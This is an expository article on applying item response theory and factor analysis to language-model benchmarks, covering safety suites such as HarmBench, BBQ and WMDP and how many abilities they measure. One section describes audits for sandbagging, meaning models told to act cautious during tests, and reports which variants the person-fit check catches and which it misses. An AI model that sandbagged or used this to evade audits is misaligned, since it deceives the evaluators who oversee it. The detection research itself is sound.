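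The fitted abilities don't come with names, and their axes can be rotated. For example, an analyst could replace arithmetic and reading with

$$g=\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad h=\frac{\theta_1-\theta_2}{\sqrt2}$$

and rotate the item weights in the same way. Every predicted probability stays the same. M now has values of 0.71 and 1.41, and N has 0.71 and 0. On the old axes, M is better at arithmetic and N at reading. On the new ones, they have the same general level, and M leans towards arithmetic. The response matrix can't show which description is right. Analysts usually choose a rotation that ties each benchmark mainly to one axis, and then name the axis after the benchmarks on it.

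### Safety tests that partly measure reasoning

In September 2026 the non-profit research institute Ai2 published *BenchMIRT*, a multidimensional analysis of 100 language models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 items. Six of the benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, test general reasoning, and the other ten come from Ai2's own safety suite. The method had no information about what each benchmark was meant to measure, yet it found two dominant dimensions, which Ai2 identifies as safety and general reasoning. Both reappeared each time the researchers repeated the analysis from scratch.

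Most benchmarks aligned with their stated purpose, but BBQ, a social bias test that evaluators usually count as a safety benchmark, aligned much more strongly with reasoning. One of its questions, about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, tests for age stereotypes but also requires the model to keep track of who is who. A low score may therefore reflect poor reasoning as well as bias.

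WMDP tests dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and a model scores higher when it refuses or fails to provide that knowledge. Like BBQ scores, WMDP scores depended more on reasoning than on safety, but better reasoners scored lower on WMDP. If a developer improves only a model's reasoning, its BBQ score will tend to rise and its WMDP score to fall, so the average of the two may hardly change.

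Two other benchmarks mix different kinds of item. WildJailbreak's harmful prompts aligned more with safety, while its harmless prompts, which check for excessive refusal, aligned more with reasoning. Most items in HarmBench, a test of compliance with harmful requests, aligned with safety, but its copyright items, such as a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", aligned with it much less.

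A safety dimension and a reasoning dimension are unsurprising in a collection of safety and reasoning tests. The results for BBQ and WMDP are more informative because they contradict the usual grouping. Repeating the analysis shows that the fitting procedure is stable, but other benchmarks or models might not give the same two dimensions.

Plushcap's *BenchMIRT*, a summary of the announcement, reports that the model predicted held-out responses with 79% accuracy, compared with 70% for a baseline built on benchmark averages. Such a baseline ignores differences between items within a benchmark, so a one-ability IRT model might also have beaten it. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the second dimension adds.

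### Several abilities within HarmBench

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for a single benchmark in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. They asked whether a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is one measurable attribute. Of the four suitable datasets in HELM Safety, a safety version of HELM, three were too easy, with average pass rates of 92 to 94%. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67%, which left enough variation to analyse.

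Their response matrix covers 81 models and 398 items. The researchers repeatedly hid a fifth of the responses, fitted different statistical models to the rest and measured the log-loss on the hidden part. Log-loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where *p* is the probability the fitted model gave the actual result, so $e^{-\text{log-loss}}$ is a typical value of *p*.

| Fitted model | Log-loss | Typical probability of the actual result |
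|---|---|---|
| One ability, two-parameter | 0.470 | 62.5% |
| One ability, with guessing parameter | 0.322 | 72.5% |
| Two abilities, no labels | 0.287 | 75.1% |
| Ten abilities, no labels | 0.284 | 75.3% |
| Three abilities, one per type of request | 0.258 | 77.3% |
| Seven abilities, one per harm domain | 0.255 | 77.5% |

The three types are direct requests, requests within a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. Assigning each item to one labelled ability worked better than letting the software spread it over ten abilities, probably because the three-ability model has fewer parameters (1,039 rather than 8,770).

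One ability was too few in every comparison, but the size of the gap depends on which one-ability model is used. Adding a guessing parameter gave most of the improvement that adding a second ability did. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* offers a possible reason. It examined eight benchmarks and found that a guessing parameter improved the fit, by a standard criterion, only on HarmBench. This is perhaps because lenient grading gave some items a minimum pass rate, and a grading fault of this kind can make it seem that the model needs another ability.

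Stewart and colleagues also compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's models after matching them on overall refusal ability. The two groups still passed a handful of items at different rates, but these differences largely disappeared when the researchers matched models on their ability for the specific type of request or harm. An overall score that mixes several abilities would produce this pattern, although the developers may also differ in particular areas.

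### Two or three factors in eight safety benchmarks

The UK AI Security Institute published *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* in August 2026. For this analysis, the researchers used the 134 of 192 models that had a valid score on every item. They fitted a two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, which gave each AI model eight ability estimates. They then used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying factors that can reproduce the correlations among many measurements.

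One factor explained 47% of the variation in the eight abilities, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. On a common index of fit, where 0.95 is the usual minimum, two factors reached 0.88 and three reached 0.97. The researchers named the three as follows:

- Refusal strictness, with HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB at one end and OR-Bench-Hard at the other. The first three reward refusing harmful requests, and OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless ones that look harmful.
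- Truthfulness, which combines TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer and is almost unrelated to refusal strictness (correlation 0.01).
- Contextual harm, which combines AdvBench with the health benchmark Health-ORSC and has a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness.

The third factor has the weakest support. A separate analysis fitted multidimensional IRT directly to the items and tested the fit on AI models left out of the estimation. The log-likelihood improved by 14,718 with a second dimension, 6,794 with a third and 2,286 with a fourth. BIC, which penalises extra parameters, was best with two dimensions. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether there are two or three.

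AdvBench and Health-ORSC are also the only two of the eight benchmarks that the study graded by matching text strings. Their shared factor might therefore partly reflect how models word their refusals rather than how they handle harm in context.

The evidence against a single safety ability is much stronger. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89 with each other but at −0.67 to −0.77 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard. A model that refuses more of everything scores higher on the first two and lower on the third, so a plain average depends on how many tests of each kind it includes. If an evaluator reverses the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging the three, 25 adaptively chosen items can reproduce the ranking with a correlation of 0.96 instead of 0.79. The reversed average is more coherent but no better as a measure of safety, because it measures strictness and would rank a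 model that refused every request first.

Within single benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items estimated HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard scores with 18 to 34% less error than ten random items. They also reproduced the full rankings with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. With 50 items, random selection estimated scores as well as adaptive selection, or better, on five of the eight benchmarks. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues also report interpretable structure in safety benchmarks and use it to reduce the number of responses an evaluation needs.

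The success of these tests on HarmBench seems to conflict with the finding that HarmBench results depend on several abilities. The choice of items may explain part of the conflict. Stewart and colleagues analysed 398 HarmBench items, 100 of them about copyright, while the Institute's study used 296. If the Institute left out the copyright items, it removed the items that fitted worst with the rest in Ai2's analysis. A short test can also rank models well on a score that combines several abilities without showing what those abilities are.

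### Auditing one model's answers

A fitted IRT model can also show when a system's answers are unlikely for its ability. The usual measure compares the log-likelihood $\ell$ of the actual answers with its expected value at that ability:

$$l_z=\frac{\ell-E[\ell]}{SD[\ell]}$$

A system that fails easy items and passes hard ones gets a strongly negative value. The Institute's researchers tested whether this value could reveal sandbagging, in which a model changes its behaviour because it recognises a test. In prompts, they told models that an evaluation was under way and instructed them to be as cautious as possible. Some prompts applied this instruction to every request, some only to the category of harm where the model was weakest, and some only to requests containing a trigger phrase.

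The check used a threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary models. It caught 28 of 31 runs with caution in one category and 29 of 30 with a trigger phrase, but only 11 of 31 with caution on every item, because a model that is more cautious on every item looks like an ordinary model with a higher ability. Comparing the model's ability on a 40-item test with an earlier estimate caught 84% of those runs, and the two checks together caught 94 to 97% of runs of each kind.

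If one model in a hundred sandbagged, about nine in ten of the models flagged by the first check would be honest. $l_z$ also assumes that one ability is enough, so an honest specialist such as system M could look suspicious on a test that mixes arithmetic and reading. The researchers reduced this risk by using only HarmBench's direct requests. They also warn that models trained to sandbag might be harder to catch than models following a prompt.

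A further audit compares individual answers without estimating ability. Among the 8,911 pairs of models, 41 were too close in ability for a 40-item test to separate on any benchmark. The two models in each of these pairs still gave different results on a median of 1,052 items. The same comparison can detect when a service has changed but kept the same name. One commercial service's results differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items, whereas repeated runs suggested that about 2% was normal.

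### Interactions between particular systems and items

A few general abilities may still miss patterns in which a particular group of systems does well on a particular group of items. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, a November paper, use a latent space item response model to find them. It places systems and items on the same two-dimensional map and lowers the chance of success as the distance between them grows:

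$$\ln\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}}=\theta_i+\beta_j-\lVert z_i-w_j\rVert$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the item's easiness, and $z_i$ and $w_j$ are the positions of the system and the item. If $\theta_i+\beta_j$ is 2, the chance of success is 82% at a distance of 0.5 and 50% at a distance of 2. As with multidimensional IRT, rotating the map does not change the predicted chances of success, so only the distances have meaning.

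The researchers applied the model to 1,348 language models and 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult tasks from BIG-bench. A version of Phi-3-mini and a DeepSeek model based on Llama differed by only 14 correct answers in total, but on 2,158 items one was right and the other wrong. Phi did much better on the order of adjectives (92.0% against 56.0%) and much worse on geometric shapes (21.6% against 55.6%).

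Many of the patterns on the map reflected the form of the answer more than a skill. Within a task, items with the same correct answer often lay close together. In Web of Lies, a set of yes-or-no puzzles, one model got all 122 items with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong, and another did the opposite. Their scores of 49% and 51% look like guessing, but a multidimensional model might represent the contrast as a second ability.

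The grading method contributed to these patterns. In a separate experiment with 18 models and four benchmarks, items grouped more strongly by correct answer when the software scored option labels such as A or B than when it scored the text of the options. The models saw the same prompt in both cases.

To separate answer form from other differences, Luo and colleagues estimated how much better or worse each model did depending on an item's correct answer. Removing this component from the scores moved the Phi model from 396th to 814th place and the DeepSeek model from 344th to 97th. The median model moved 61 places. The new ranking isn't necessarily more accurate, because a similar adjustment to the label-based results of 17 models reduced their correlation with the ranking from option text from 0.98 to 0.88.

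Some interactions remained after this step. In a subset of 100 models, the researchers first gave each model a separate effect for every combination of task and correct answer. Adding the map then raised the typical probability assigned to a hidden result from 70.2% to 71.7%. The gain was small, but it appeared in all ten repetitions.

### One dominant factor in capability tests

Capability tests give more support to using a single number. A 2025 analysis that condensed six popular benchmarks, including ARC and GSM8K, found one underlying factor that captured most of the variation in their scores. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* also notes that capability scores correlate strongly within and across benchmarks. On METR's software tasks, one ability per system closely reproduced the published time horizons, but repeated attempts at the same task were more consistent than a single ability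 could explain.

Epoch AI calculates its one-number index from tests as different as Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-bench Verified and a creative writing benchmark. The calculation assumes a common capability, so the index isn't evidence that one exists. The index is a reasonable summary if systems that do well on some of these tests usually do well on the others.

A dominant factor doesn't mean that systems have only one skill, because skills that rise together across a pool produce the same result. If every pair of *k* benchmarks has a correlation of *r*, the largest share of the variation that one dimension can capture is

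$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

Suppose performance on each of eight benchmarks is the sum of a general ability and a separate skill, and each skill has a variance of 1. In a pool that ranges from tiny models to the largest, general ability might have a variance of 4. The correlation between benchmarks is then 0.8, and one dimension captures 82.5% of the variation. If an evaluator keeps only models of similar strength, so that general ability has a variance of 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.2 and one dimension captures 30%, even though the separate skills vary as much as before. A single number may therefore describe progress over several years well but be a poor guide to choosing between two leading models.

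*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) estimates both an overall score and a score for each subject, using the responses of 4,272 language models to 13,232 MMLU items in 56 subjects. It uses similarities between subjects to make both kinds of score more reliable. This avoids having to choose between one ability and many, but the reader still has to decide which score matters.

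### How the choice of benchmarks and models affects the count

A factor analysis can find only differences that the chosen tests reveal. With *p* benchmark scores, testing whether *m* factors fit requires

$$(p-m)^2\ge p+m$$

Eight scores can yield at most four factors, however many abilities the models have. The Institute's suite contains five tests of refusing harmful requests and only one of truthfulness, so refusal was always likely to be prominent.

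The other tests in a collection can also change what a factor appears to mean. Lalor and colleagues reproduce a 2023 factor analysis by Burnell, Hao and colleagues of 27 tasks, mostly tests of capability. The analysis produced three factors, roughly corresponding to comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. TruthfulQA and BBQ both belonged almost entirely to the reasoning factor, along with mathematics problems. The result for BBQ agrees with Ai2's, which came from a different analysis three years later. TruthfulQA also helped to define a truthfulness factor in the safety study, but that suite had no reasoning tests, so the factor may partly reflect reasoning ability.

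The number of factors doesn't necessarily grow with the number of benchmarks. Ai2 found two dominant dimensions in 16 benchmarks, while HarmBench alone supported three. A broad collection brings out the largest differences between models, and an analysis of one benchmark can pick up finer ones. Neither number is a count of the skills AI systems have. ADeLe's 18 dimensions describe what items demand, and two demands will merge into one factor if each system in the pool meets one as well as it meets the other.

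The answer also depends on which models are compared. The three datasets that Stewart and colleagues set aside might have revealed differences among weaker models, and the researchers limit their conclusions to the models they tested. According to Plushcap, Ai2's results come from models that predate March 2025. The Institute's models are more recent but range from about 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Neither analysis shows how many abilities an evaluator would need to measure to compare only the leading systems of late 2026.
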